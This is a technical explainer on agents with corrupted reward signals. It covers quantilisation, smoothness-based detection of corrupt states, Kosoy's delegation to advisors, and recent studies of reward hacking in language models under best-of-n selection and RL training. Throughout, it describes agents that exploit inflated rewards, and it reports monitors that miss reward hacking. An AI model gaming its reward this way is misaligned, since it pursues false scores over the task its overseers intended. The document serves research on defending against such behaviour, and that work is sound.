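Cross-checking requires feedback about a state from somewhere else, and Everitt and colleagues point out that agents with such feedback are often harder to build than agents that learn from ordinary rewards. An agent that has only its own observed rewards can still limit the harm from corruption. It can choose at random among many states with high observed rewards, so that a few false ones rarely determine the outcome. If true rewards change gradually from state to state, it can also discard observed rewards that differ too sharply from those of nearby states. Both methods depend on assumptions about where corruption occurs, and the No Free Lunch theorem applies without them.

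### Quantilising agents

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilisers in 2016 as agents that optimise only to a limited degree. Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to CRMDPs. Their quantilising agent has a threshold δ below 1 and follows three steps:

1. It moves at random until it has visited every state at least once.
2. It lists all states with an observed reward of at least δ.
3. It picks one state from the list, each with the same probability, goes there and stays.

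Theorem 23 of their paper bounds its regret when at most q states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Suppose for simplicity that no state is known to be safe.

In an easy environment, at most a fraction δ of the |S| states have a reward below δ, so the list contains at least (1 − δ)|S| states. At most q of them are corrupt and might have a true reward of 0. The rest have a true reward of at least δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

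δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

The informed policy earns at most 1 per step, so the long-run regret per step is at most 1 minus this expression. A higher threshold raises the reward of the honest states on the list but shortens the list, so that corrupt states may make up more of it. The expression is largest when (1 − δ)² = q/|S|, which gives δ = 1 − √(q/|S|) and the bound

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

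The published proof has a small gap. The easy-environment assumption is about true rewards, but the agent builds its list from observed ones, so corruption could keep good states off the list by lowering their observed rewards. The bound still holds, because each corrupt state whose good reward is hidden leaves one fewer corrupt state that can falsely appear good.

| Corrupt states | Best threshold δ | Bound on regret per step |
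|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 25 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 2 in 6 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

When 2 of 1,000 states are corrupt, the regret bound is 0.09, but the RL and CR agents can have a regret of 0.999 under the same conditions (Theorem 16).

The last row describes the building with six rooms, where the bound is only slightly below the five sixths that the RL agent can lose. The agent's actual regret there is lower than the bound. A threshold of 0.42 puts rooms 3 to 6 on the list. In the worst case that the assumptions allow for these readings, rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt, and the agent earns an average of 13/24 per step, a regret of 0.46. But a robot that ignored its readings and picked one of the six rooms at random would have a regret of only 0.42.

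Choosing a state at random does well here because true rewards in an easy environment average more than one half, which keeps regret below 0.5 per step. The regret bound for quantilisation is below 0.5 only if fewer than about 8.6 percent of states are corrupt.

### Why randomising helps

An agent that maximises its readings seeks out errors that inflate them. In the shower and boat race examples, the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers. If corruption were unrelated to the agent's preferences, the state with the highest reading would be corrupt no more often than any other, and choosing at random would have no advantage over choosing that state.

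Everitt and colleagues compare the remedy to one for Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few particular ones. Shuffling each list before sorting it makes the algorithm fast on average for any list. Similarly, a quantilising agent does not always choose the same state, so an error in any one state would not always mislead it.

The guarantee holds on average over the agent's random choice of state. In any one run, the agent picks one state and stays there, so it can still lose everything. Drawing a new state every thousand steps would barely change its expected reward in an easy environment, but the good and bad draws would average out within a single run.

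Other kinds of randomness do not give the same protection. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use ε-greedy choice, which takes a random action on a small fraction ε of steps and the action with the highest estimated value on the rest. Others use softmax choice, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its estimated value. In the earlier environment, 1 action leads to state 1 and the other 99 lead to state 2. Suppose state 1 has a true and observed reward of 0.9, while state 2 has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0.

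With ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent reaches state 1 in one step out of 1,000. A softmax agent reaches it in at most one step out of 100, because the other 99 actions all look better. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.5 lists both states and picks each with probability one half, so its regret is 0.45 per step no matter how many actions lead to state 2.

### Sampling policies instead of states

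Agents often cannot get much reward by staying in one state. The boat, for example, has to keep moving. Letting the agent choose at random among policies with high observed reward would recreate the problem with softmax. If there are a thousand ways to pass through one corrupt state, most of those policies may get their reward from it.

The general version therefore counts the states that supply a policy's reward. It assumes that an agent following a fixed policy π spends a long-run fraction d(s) of its time in each state s, wherever it starts. State s contributes d(s) · R̂(s) to the policy's reward. A set of n states supports the policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ/n.

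Suppose a robot circles through four rooms with observed rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 and spends a quarter of its time in each. The second and fourth rooms each contribute 1/4 to the average observed reward. Together they support the policy at level 1/2, because 1/2 divided between the two rooms is 1/4 each.

The agent estimates these contributions for every fixed policy and finds non-overlapping supporting sets that together cover as many states as possible. It then draws a state at random from their union and follows the policy whose set contains that state.

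For example, suppose policy A has one state in its supporting set and policy B has nine. The agent follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. If A's only state is corrupt, the agent loses everything when it follows A. If one of B's states is corrupt, it loses up to a ninth of δ when it follows B. In either case, the expected true reward is at least 0.9δ per step. In general, Theorem 28 bounds the regret per step by at most 1 − δ(1 − q/N), where N is the total number of states in the sets.

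The bound is weak when the agent has to travel between rewards. If a robot gets an observed reward of 1 every tenth step and 0 otherwise, δ is at most 0.1, so the bound on regret is at least 0.9. This overstates the loss because the proof compares the agent's reward with a reward of 1 at every step, which even the informed policy couldn't earn in this environment.

Everitt and colleagues intend this version for theory only. Even a grid with 25 tiles and five actions has 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies that assign one fixed action to each tile.

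### The 2017 gridworld test

They tested quantilisation on a grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and all other tiles gave 0.1. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and the environment never reset. Each figure below is the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps, except in the last row, which is calculated and does not come from the paper. That row gives the expected reward of an agent that chooses among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile with equal probability, as the definition implies for all three thresholds.

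| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Quantilising, calculated | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. With four goals, the quantilising agents observed about as much reward as Q-learning but earned more than 70 times as much true reward. Their results varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, as one would expect if an agent has a one in five chance of settling on the corrupt tile and earning nothing.

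The threshold of 0.8 is the theorem's recommended value for 1 corrupt tile in 25. It guarantees a true reward of 0.64, but only if at least five tiles have a true reward of 0.8 or more. None of the grids has that many, though the agents with four goals still earned more than 0.64. With one goal, the list contains one good tile and one corrupt one, so even an ideal quantiliser would earn only 0.45.

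This shortage of good tiles does not explain why the agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.049. It must have ended up on the corrupt tile far more than half the time, perhaps because it settled there before it found the goal. Everitt and colleagues report that having more than one goal tile greatly improves the results, but they do not explain this agent's result.

### Base distributions

Taylor's original quantiliser starts from a base distribution that designers consider safe, such as the distribution of actions a person would take, rather than treating all options as equally likely. This connects it to methods that keep an agent close to an advisor's policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula in which the quantiliser orders the options by estimated utility and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction f of the base probability. It then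 divides the probability of each by f so that they add up to 1. If several options tie at the boundary, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

A quantiliser makes no option more than 1/f times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the base distribution leads to a harmful action once in a million choices, a quantiliser with f = 0.01 takes that action at most once in 10,000. The same factor limits how much a quantiliser can increase any expected harm that the utility estimate omits.

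Taylor also proved that quantilisation gets the most utility under a limit on worst-case cost when designers know only that the base distribution's expected cost is low. All of that cost could come from the option whose probability a policy raises by the largest factor, so limiting worst-case cost means limiting this factor. The agent then does best by shifting as much probability as the limit allows to the options that look best, which is what a quantiliser does.

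*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected any of them. But it is unclear where designers would get a trusted base distribution or how they would choose the acceptable risk. Making f smaller appears to improve performance but increases the risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. If the option with the highest score is harmful and has a base probability of 0.001, the quantiliser picks it 1 percent of the time at f = 0.1, 10 percent at f = 0.01 and always at f = 0.001.

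The guarantee is also harder to keep over long tasks. If an agent quantilises each of 100 actions separately with f = 0.01, a whole sequence of actions can become 100¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The agent must instead quantilise once over complete policies, but it will then rarely do anything that the base distribution makes very unlikely, however useful it might be.

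### Limited optimisation in language models

In work from 2025 and 2026, the methods most similar to quantilisation choose among a language model's answers. Best-of-n draws n answers from the model, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. It makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the model, so best-of-100 resembles a quantiliser with f = 0.01.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of best-of-n finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. If 1 answer in 10,000 gets the top score through an error, best-of-100 returns such an answer about 1 percent of the time, and best-of-10,000 about 63 percent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an algorithm to find the hacking threshold, the point beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward.

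The same problem occurs in robots. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control a robot from camera images and instructions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose scores were too high. The paper tests soft best-of-$N$ as one countermeasure, which uses a softmax to spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates.

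Softmax failed in the environment with 100 actions because nearly every action led to the corrupt state. Soft best-of-n chooses among samples from a trained model, and that model may produce exploits only rarely. The protection against exploits comes mostly from this base distribution, as in Taylor's quantiliser.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a selection rule that adds randomness to protect private data. If the errors in the scores follow a normal distribution, the average error of the answer that best-of-n selects grows without limit as n increases. With the added randomness, the average error approaches σᵣ²/σ, where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the errors and σ is the scale of the randomness. If both are 1 and the answers differ only in their errors, this limit is 1, whereas ordinary best-of-n reaches an average error of about 3.2 with 1,000 answers.

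Randomising may not be the best defence if the agent can detect unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests a pessimistic rule that lowers an answer's score according to how unfamiliar it is, measured by a neural network's error in predicting its features. In tests with up to 512 answers, this rule withstood reward hacking better than soft best-of-n and a version that draws a random number of answers. Adding those methods to the pessimistic rule made little difference.

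A coarser score can also help. Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) report in *Discretizing Reward Models* that replacing continuous rewards with discrete ones reduced reward hacking and improved the policies. The quantilising agent's list is similarly coarse, since a reading of 1 counts no more than any other reading above the threshold.

### Smooth rewards and spiky corruption

Quantilisation leaves corrupt states among those the agent can choose. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) instead try to identify the corrupt states. They judge whether the observed reward in a visited state is true by using smoothness, which Turchetta and colleagues had used to judge whether an unvisited state was safe.

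Their model, the spiky CRMDP, adds a distance d(x, y) between any two states, which the designers supply. It also needs a measure of how badly a state's reading violates smoothness. A pair of states violates smoothness if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. One measure counts a state's violations. The other adds up their sizes, so the total violation of x against a set of states A is

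V_A(x) = Σ max(0, |R̂(x) − R̂(y)| − d(x, y)),

where the sum runs over all states y in A. The published formula has min instead of max, which seems to be a misprint. With min, violations would count as 0 and the other pairs as negative numbers, although the paper requires the measure never to be negative.

A spiky CRMDP satisfies three conditions:

- At least one state is non-corrupt.
- The true rewards of any two states differ by no more than the distance between them.
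- Every corrupt state has a larger violation against the non-corrupt states alone than any non-corrupt state has against all states.

The table shows a corridor of five tiles, with a distance of 1 between neighbours and a faulty sensor on tile 1.

| Tile | True reward | Observed reward | Total violation against all tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
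| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Tile 1's reading differs from tile 2's by 4 at a distance of 1, and from tile 3's by 3 at a distance of 2, so its total violation is 3 + 1 = 4. Tiles 2 and 3 are uncorrupted but still have violations because each is paired with tile 1.

The detection algorithm sorts the states by total violation, from largest to smallest, and goes down the list, comparing each state only with the states it has not yet marked as corrupt. If any violation remains, it marks the state as corrupt and moves on; otherwise, it stops. In the corridor, it marks tile 1 and then stops at tile 2, which has no violation once tile 1 is excluded.

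Under the three conditions, the algorithm always finds exactly the corrupt states. By the third condition, they are all at the top of the list, and each still has a violation when the algorithm reaches it. Once the algorithm has marked them all, only true readings remain, and by the second condition these have no violations.

### Learning from the remaining readings

After removing the false readings, the agent can use the true ones to limit what the missing rewards could be. Let y range over the non-corrupt states. The true reward of a state x is at least

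lb(x) = max over y of [Ṙ(y) − d(x, y)]

and at most

ub(x) = min over y of [Ṙ(y) + d(x, y)].

For tile 1 in the corridor, the lower bound is 6 and the upper bound is 8. In a non-corrupt state, both bounds equal the true reward.

Mancuso and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy by maximising the lower bound lb, provided that some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state. This policy earns the same total under lb as under the true reward. Any policy that maximises lb earns at least that total under lb, and its true reward is no lower than its total under lb, so it is optimal too.

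Without this condition, an agent can maximise the upper bound instead. Its regret is then at most the expected sum of ub(x) − lb(x) over the states it visits, maximised over the policies that are optimal under ub. In the corridor, each visit to tile 1 adds 2 to this sum. Mancuso and colleagues do not consider the regret bound very useful in itself, because it can be as large as the gap between the best and worst possible totals. They suggest that an agent with access to a supervisor could ask about the state whose true reward would reduce the regret bound the most.

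An agent that cannot hold all states in memory can run the detector on one trajectory at a time and train on the lower bounds it has computed so far. The third condition must then hold within every possible trajectory, which excludes many more environments.

### The two spiky gridworlds

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two 5-by-5 grids. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal in the opposite corner has a true reward of 10. Rewards fall by 1 with each ring of tiles around the goal, down to 6. In the first grid, Corners, the two remaining corners have a true reward of 6 but show 11. The second grid, OnTheWay, adds two corrupt tiles in the middle that lie on every optimal route. All agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

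| Grid | Agent | Average true reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | PPO on observed reward | 48 | 5,421 |
| Corners | PPO on true reward | 64 | 31,410 |
| Corners | PPO with detection | 64 | 57,000 |
| OnTheWay | PPO on observed reward | 48 | 4,194 |
| OnTheWay | PPO on true reward | 64 | 45,310 |
| OnTheWay | PPO with detection | 64 | 94,380 |

The totals match episodes of eight steps. An agent that goes straight to a corrupt corner observes a reward of 6 three times and 11 five times, a total of 73, while its true reward is 8 × 6 = 48. The best route to the goal gives 64. The agent with detection found this route in both grids, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes in Corners and 2.1 times as many in OnTheWay as the agent with access to the true reward. Mancuso and colleagues warn that these episode counts are noisy.

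The theorem does not cover OnTheWay, because no optimal policy there can avoid corruption. The method probably succeeded because the lower bounds happen to equal the true rewards. The two middle tiles are each next to a tile with a reward of 9, which gives them a lower bound of 8. The paper's drawing of the grid shows their true reward as 6, but the reported total of 64 is possible only if it is 8. The rule about distance from the goal also implies 8. A grid with looser bounds would have been a harder test.

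### Outliers in language models

Recent work on language models often also assumes that exploits look different from ordinary answers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model that compresses each answer into a short description, keeping mainly what helps to predict human preferences. They compare these descriptions for a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, the descriptions of answers that exploited the reward lay far from those of the earlier answers.

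The method measures how far an answer is from the earlier answers using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the earlier answers vary in each direction. If those answers follow a normal distribution, the distance can be converted into a probability, and the method flags any answer with a probability below a threshold such as 0.01. The share of flagged answers indicates how severe the hacking is, and developers can use it to decide when to stop training.

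Even without hacking, about 1 percent of answers would fall below this limit. The method could also flag a new kind of answer that is really better, or miss an exploit that resembles ordinary answers.

High scores are not enough to decide such cases, because good answers receive them too. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore trains its detector on the reward model's internal representations. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how well detectors could locate the start of reward hacking in six training runs. Monitors that followed a fixed sequence of reasoning steps missed it in three runs, and access to the score did not make them more accurate in the other three. The spiky detector also needs more than rewards, because it uses the designers' distance function.

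Other methods look for outliers among repeated readings of the same state. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary change a portion of the reward data arbitrarily, and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends the problem to corrupted state data. If most readings of a state are correct, an estimate that gives little weight to extreme values remains accurate. In the shower every reading is 1, so the false readings don't stand out as outliers.

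### When corruption is common or smooth

Quantilisation's regret bound depends only on how many states are corrupt, not on the form the corruption takes. If a quarter of all states are corrupt, the bound is 0.75 per step, worse than the 0.5 guaranteed for a blind choice in an easy environment.

The spiky detector can fail when corrupt states lie next to each other. If the first three tiles of the corridor all show 11, for example, their readings match and the only violation left is between tiles 3 and 4. These two tiles tie for first place on the list, so the algorithm marks one of them, possibly the uncorrupted tile 4, and stops, leaving tiles 1 and 2 with their false readings.

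Corruption that fades gradually can go undetected. If the five tiles show 12, 11, 10, 9 and 10, no pair violates smoothness. The agent trusts every reading and settles on tile 1, where the true reward is 6, even though tile 5 has a true reward of 10.

However, smooth corruption has to affect many states if the error is large. When no pair of tiles violates smoothness, the observed and true rewards can each change by at most 1 between neighbours, so the error can change by at most 2. In the interior of a large grid, an error of 10 on one tile therefore requires errors on all 41 tiles within four steps, which is 0.41 percent of the states in a 100 by 100 grid. If that grid also met the easy-environment conditions, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, a quantilising agent would have a regret of at most 0.12 per step. Quantilisation can thus limit the damage from some errors that the detector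 misses.

When corruption is rare and spiky, the detector does better than the quantilising agent. In Corners, a quantilising agent with a threshold of 9 would list six tiles, two of them corrupt. If it could stay on any tile, it would earn 8.2 per step on average, whereas an agent that had identified the corrupt corners could earn 10.

The detector also requires the true reward to be smooth, which excludes many tasks where reward comes only from reaching a goal. In the 2017 gridworld, a goal tile with a reward of 0.9 among tiles with rewards of 0.1 looks almost the same as the corrupt tile, which shows a reward of 1. If the corrupt tile had also shown 0.9, only someone who already knew which tile was the goal could have chosen distances that separated the two.

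*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) keeps the assumption that true rewards are smooth. It allows corruption of any shape but limits the total corruption over the whole run to a budget C. Its algorithms achieve sublinear regret even if the agent does not know C. A sensor that is wrong by 1 on every visit uses up the budget after C visits, so this guarantee does not cover a robot that keeps returning to the shower.

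## Delegating to an advisor who avoids corrupt states

Quantilisation and smoothness tests use only the rewards the agent observes, but they work only if corruption is rare or stands out. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, studies agents that can also hand a decision to an advisor. The cleaning robot cannot tell from its sensor that the shower is corrupt, but it can notice that a person who knows the flat never goes there.

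*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent one extra action, written ⊥. When the agent chooses ⊥, the advisor picks an ordinary action, with the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent then observes the advisor's action and the new state. The agent has a single lifetime without resets, and the environment may contain traps. Kosoy argues that people already know how to avoid traps in any task they can do themselves, but that much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, though an advisor can pass it on by acting.

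Without an advisor, no policy has a worst-case regret below t/2 in the example of the two rooms whose doors lock behind the robot. Suppose an advisor knows which room is good and, at each step in the corridor, enters it with probability 0.1 and otherwise waits. A robot that delegates until the advisor enters needs ten steps on average, nine more than the informed policy, so its expected regret is at most 9, however long the run.

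An agent that always delegates can perform poorly. For example, if no action can do lasting damage, even an advisor who acts at random avoids traps, but an agent that always delegates to this advisor loses reward at every step. The agent has to learn from the advisor and then do better by acting alone.

### When only the advisor knows the reward

Kosoy first studied a harder problem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function and the advisor knows both. This is a special case of CIRL, in which an agent infers the reward from a person's actions.

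Let t be the planning horizon, so that a reward n steps ahead has weight e^(−n/t). The main theorem covers advisors who are soft maximisers. If an action loses a fraction L of the highest possible total reward, such an advisor is e^(−βL) times as likely to take it as to take the best action. The theorem requires β, which measures the advisor's rationality, to grow faster than t^(2/3).

In an example from the discussion below the post, action 0 leads to a trap, action 1 earns nothing and action 2 earns 1. Suppose t is a million and β is t^(3/4), or about 31,600. Action 1 loses only one step's reward out of a million, so the advisor takes it almost as often as action 2, 49.2 percent of the time compared with 50.8 percent. Action 0 loses almost all the reward, so the advisor practically never takes it. Alone, the advisor would earn about half the possible reward. The agent learns which action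 the advisor slightly prefers and earns nearly all the possible reward if the horizon is long enough.

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. The agent acts alone if some action has an expected loss below t^(−1/3)/β, and delegates otherwise. It therefore loses at most t^(2/3)/β by acting alone for about t steps. It also delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β each time, for a total of about t^(2/3)/β. Both losses approach zero as the horizon grows if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

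A commenter objected that a soft maximiser always has some chance of entering the trap, so regret should grow linearly with time. Kosoy replied that both policies depend on t, and that this chance goes to zero as t grows. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it requires the advisor to become more careful as the horizon gets longer. A person with a fixed rate of fatal mistakes does not satisfy this condition.

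An advisor may also have mistaken beliefs about the environment. If the agent's prior treats these beliefs as well calibrated, the agent does about as well in the long run as anyone could with the advisor's beliefs. It will not discover a trap that looks safe to the advisor.

Corruption in this model is an event after which the advisor's actions no longer carry information, for example because someone has sabotaged the channel or manipulated the advisor. The advisor must avoid this event as if the agent would act as badly as possible from then on. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this requirement much too strong in general, since by then the agent may have learned enough to detect the corruption and continue without the advisor.

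### Sane advisors

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, lets the agent observe the reward and asks much less of the advisor. In the 2019 version of the definition, an advisor is ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor takes only actions that preserve long-run value.
- The advisor takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

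Formally, the first condition lets the advisor take only actions that maximise the limit of Q(s, a, γ) as γ approaches 1. Here Q(s, a, γ) is the highest discounted reward the agent can still get after taking action a in state s, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. The condition allows the advisor to waste a step in an environment without traps, because this lowers Q by at most 1 − γ, which vanishes in the limit. It forbids entering a room that has no reward and locks behind the agent, because this lowers Q by a fixed amount however close γ is to 1.

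"Optimal" in the second condition means optimal for every γ close enough to 1. With ε = 0.01, the advisor may waste almost 99 steps in 100.

| Version | What the agent knows about reward | What the advisor must do | Total regret over n steps, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse form, 2017 | Nothing at first | Almost never enter traps, and choose the best action most often | n^(2/3) |
| Merely sane advisor, 2017 | It observes the reward | Never enter traps, and sometimes act near-optimally | n^(3/4) |
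| 2019 paper | It knows the reward function | Never enter traps, and sometimes act optimally | n^(3/4) |

### The algorithm

In the 2019 paper, the agent starts with N hypotheses, all equally probable. Each one consists of a transition function and a policy that the advisor might be following. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current belief and adopts the policy that would be optimal if the hypothesis were true.
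2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that remain. If the advisor might take this action in this state under every one of them, the agent takes it. If even one hypothesis gives the action a probability of zero, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the new state and any action by the advisor.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

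If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the test, and delegates when no action does. The intervals only determine when the agent reconsiders its policy, and nothing resets between them.

As long as the true hypothesis remains, any action that passes the test is one the real advisor might take, so it preserves long-run value. The agent does not need to have seen the advisor in that exact state, because each hypothesis predicts the advisor's behaviour in every state. Discarding unlikely hypotheses carries a small risk of discarding the true one, but otherwise a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make the agent delegate.

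The number of delegations stays limited because each one is informative. When the agent delegates instead of following its sampled policy, the sampled hypothesis gives the advisor a probability above ε of taking the action in question. Some other hypothesis, with a probability of at least η, rules the action out. The advisor's choice therefore helps to tell them apart. Measured as entropy, the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, and each delegation reduces it on average by an amount of order ηε. For a similar procedure, Kosoy bounds the expected number of delegations by

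ln N / (η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^((1 − ε)/ε))),

which is of order ln N/(ηε).

### The regret bound

Kosoy proves that the regret per step, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant times

ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²)(1/ε + |A|),

where |A| is the number of actions and t̄ is roughly the reward that a non-fatal mistake can cost. The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The second covers the cost of changing policies between intervals, the third the reward lost while following a wrong hypothesis, and the fourth the reward lost through delegation.

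A larger η reduces delegation but makes it more likely that the agent discards the truth. Longer intervals mean fewer changes of policy but more time spent on a wrong one. If η shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. For γ close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis is then at most

C · [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + |A|)(t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

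where C is a constant. This regret is already multiplied by 1 − γ, so it goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. The undivided total is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

With all constants set to 1, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives 10 delegations and a loss of 0.1 per step, and a horizon of 100 million gives 100 delegations and a loss of 0.01 per step. But the constants matter a great deal. If ε is 0.1, there are three actions, and t̄ and C are both 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only at a horizon of about 12 million steps with two hypotheses, and about 10¹⁸ steps with 100 hypotheses. The theorem shows that an agent can learn in an environment with traps, but it gives no useful estimate of how long this takes.

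Designers must also set η and T for a particular discount factor in advance. The proof covers finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

### Corrupt states as traps

The 2019 paper assumes that the agent knows the reward function, so it does not address corrupt rewards. The 2017 post does, by requiring the advisor to be sane only in a set U of uncorrupt states, which contains the starting state. Kosoy calls an advisor locally ε-sane if four conditions hold in every state in U:

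- No action the advisor might take leads out of U.
- Every action the advisor might take preserves long-run value.
- The advisor takes a near-optimal action with probability greater than ε.
- Some near-optimal action is certain to stay in U.

In a corrupt state, the advisor may do anything and the reward signal may be wrong. Two hypotheses can disagree about a state's reward only if at least one of them classifies the state as corrupt.

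The agent then rewrites each hypothesis by merging all corrupt states into a single state with zero reward and no exit, leaving transitions between uncorrupt states unchanged. The rewritten hypotheses all share one reward function, and a locally sane advisor is sane under them, so the theorem for sane advisors applies.

The agent's regret in true reward is still of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) in the original environment, for two reasons. Under the fourth condition, the informed policy loses almost nothing by staying out of corrupt states, so its value is nearly the same before and after the rewriting. The agent also receives at least as much reward in the original environment as in the rewritten one, because zero is the lowest possible reward.

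The result also applies to environments with traps. One step in the proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start, which a commenter took to rule out traps, but this assumption only drops states that the agent could never enter.

### A worked example with three rooms

Suppose the cleaning robot starts in the hall, knows the floor plan and considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either the shower's sensor works, or it is broken and the shower is corrupt.

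| Room | Observed reward | True reward if the sensor works | True reward if it is broken | Rewritten hypothesis for a broken sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, with no exit |

If the sensor works, the advisor chooses the shower with probability 0.2 and the kitchen with probability 0.8, whichever room the robot is in. If the sensor is broken, the advisor always chooses the kitchen. The robot discards any hypothesis whose probability is below η = 0.01.

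Suppose the sensor is broken. When the robot samples the hypothesis that it is broken, it plans to go to the kitchen. The advisor might go there under either hypothesis, so the robot goes without delegating. When the robot samples the hypothesis that the sensor works, it plans to go to the shower. The advisor would never go there if the sensor were broken, so the robot delegates, and the advisor chooses the kitchen.

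This choice had a probability of 0.8 if the sensor works and 1 if it is broken, so the odds that the sensor works fall by a fifth. After 21 delegations, the probability of a working sensor is below 0.01 and the robot discards that hypothesis. The general formula allows about 880 delegations here. The robot's regret is zero because it has been in the kitchen since its first step.

Now suppose the sensor works. Once the advisor enters the shower, the robot can rule out a broken sensor, and it stays in the shower. Until then, it loses 0.2 for each step in the kitchen. If the advisor chooses the kitchen 21 times in a row, which has a 0.9 percent chance of happening, the robot discards the true hypothesis and loses 0.2 per step forever. The term ηN in the regret bound accounts for this kind of error.

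Without an advisor, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.16t here. An advisor's choices depend on whether the sensor works, so the robot can use them to tell the two environments apart.

The robot in this example also relies on the advisor never entering a corrupt state. If the sensor is broken but the advisor wanders into the shower 1 percent of the time, there is a 19 percent chance that it does so at least once in 21 delegations. The robot then concludes that the sensor works and stays in the shower, losing 0.8 per step. The sensor cannot correct the mistake, and neither can the rewritten hypothesis, which assigns zero probability to any ordinary observation in the shower.

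The fourth condition also rules out cases where a corrupt state is worth visiting. If the shower were corrupt but had a true reward of 1, the best policy would lead into it, so no advisor could be locally sane. The theorem therefore does not apply to the earlier case in which the policy with the lowest worst-case regret spent 40 percent of its time in a corrupt room.

### Weaker assumptions about the advisor

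Kosoy acknowledges that local sanity is unrealistic for people. The assumption also rules out one of her intended uses, an AI system that prevents catastrophes its advisor could not prevent alone, such as those caused by another, dangerous AI system.

She therefore extended the model to advisors who have a small chance of losing long-run value or entering a corrupt state. Suppose each action by the advisor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. An advisor acting alone for 100 million steps would almost certainly cause one. If the agent delegates only 100 times and causes no catastrophe itself, the risk is about 1 in 10,000. But the agent can no longer treat every action the advisor might take as safe, because the advisor might now take a catastrophic one.

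A second extension, for the inverse form, allows degrees of corruption. The less often the advisor takes an action, the larger the action's implied loss of value. The agent can rely on these implied losses if, for every policy, their discounted total is at least the value that the policy actually loses. An action that the advisor never takes has an infinite implied loss, which covers complete corruption.

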